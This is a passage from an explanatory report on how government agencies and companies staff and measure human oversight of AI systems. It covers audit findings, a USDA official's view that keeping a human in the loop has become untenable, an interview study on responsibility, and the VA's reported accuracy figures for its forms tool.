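After the inspectors issued an early warning in January, the VA gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. It aims to finish guidance on the clinical use of AI by April 2027, covering staff responsibilities, training, performance tests and penalties for inappropriate use. Penalties are reasonable for clinicians who ignore a clear rule, but if the VA punishes clinicians for missing errors they had no time to look for, it risks creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

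### What national audit offices have examined

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their AI inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Those early inventories had none of the current questions on training and fail-safes, so the result is better evidence of how reliable self-reporting is than of how well human oversight works.

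The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 government organisations that were using or had used 433 AI systems. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The auditors also saw an incentive for organisations to classify systems as low risk, similar to the one M-25-21 creates in the United States.

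These findings are about systems, not the people who check them, but a missing risk assessment also weakens the human check. A benefits official can't look for a model's typical errors if nobody has worked out what those errors are. Many of the systems were still experimental, so some organisations may have planned to assess the risks later.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also examines individual algorithms in more depth. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported problems including inadequate control over performance, bias and unauthorised access. These audits cover few systems. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) told parliament that the auditors would examine three algorithms that year, as in previous years.

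### Finding people to do the work

At DHS, the privacy office and the civil rights office are supposed to make sure that AI systems respect people's rights. An audit by the department's inspector general found that both were short of resources, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The privacy office did not track required reviews effectively, and the civil rights office had no formal framework for assessing AI. DHS had assigned what Gaube and colleagues call systemic and compliance oversight, but had not equipped the people responsible for it.

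In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. He would let AI agents work alone if they had minimal permissions and the agency monitored its networks continuously. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, who wants to keep people in the loop and argues that those who deploy AI remain responsible for the consequences.

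Remarks by two officials at a conference are weaker evidence than a survey, and Rojas gave no figures. But he was more candid than an organisation that requires human approval and leaves nobody enough time to give it. Limiting an agent's permissions and responding to alarms still takes skilled people, and an agency that has lost staff may lack them too.

Companies have similar problems with responsibility. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports hour-long interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. All worked at organisations that used AI in their core business, in fields such as cybersecurity, data analytics and customer support. The researchers asked about the difficulties of assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy, and grouped the answers by theme.

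| Theme | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to use AI without properly considering the risks | 13 |
| Organisations need clearer lines of responsibility | 10 |
| Organisations have to take suppliers' compliance on faith | 10 |
| Staff lack the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it | 6 |
| Organisations are forming AI councils or steering committees | 3 |
| Auditors face financial pressure to sign off compliance | 2 |

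The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the numbers don't measure how common these problems are among companies in general. But they suggest that basic questions about who is responsible remain unsettled even where AI is well established. The study focused on governance and compliance, so it is better evidence about how companies assign responsibility than about how they check AI outputs day to day.

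The last two themes in the table come from only a few people, but they affect how much we can conclude from a certificate or a committee. A company can form an AI council without giving any reviewer more time. And if auditors feel pressure to approve their clients, a certificate may not even confirm that the role is properly documented.

### Measuring what people catch

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks and similar documents published between 2018 and 2026, including NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Users can filter the measures by who should carry them out and at what stage. The project states that the database shows what the literature proposes, not what organisations do or how well the measures work. We therefore can't use the number of measures on human oversight to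 estimate how many organisations have a capable overseer.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who oversee AI agents, reports that empirical research has only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real settings. It describes most work on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

Organisations publish some performance figures, but these often describe the AI system alone. For example, the VA has a tool that fills in answers on forms about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and a claims processor completes each form. According to Military Times, the VA reported that the tool was 98.12% accurate and had been used on more than 181,000 forms. If that accuracy figure meant 1.88% of forms contained an error, about 3,400 forms would have needed correction. The figures don't show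 how many of those forms the claims processors corrected, or how many correct answers they changed.

In its inventory entries for several healthcare systems, the VA acknowledges that wrong outputs could affect care if nobody detects and corrects them, and presents clinician training and oversight as ways to reduce the risk. This kind of measurement would test that assumption. It may be true, but training did not prevent serious errors among the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

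GAO officials told Military Times that oversight depends on records an independent outsider can follow. They want organisations to be able to show who is responsible for a system, to monitor its error rates and to set thresholds for correcting or retiring it. The EDPS checklist also includes the rate at which the people who check the system detect errors. The nine questions on risk management in OMB's guidance have no field where a US agency could report this rate.
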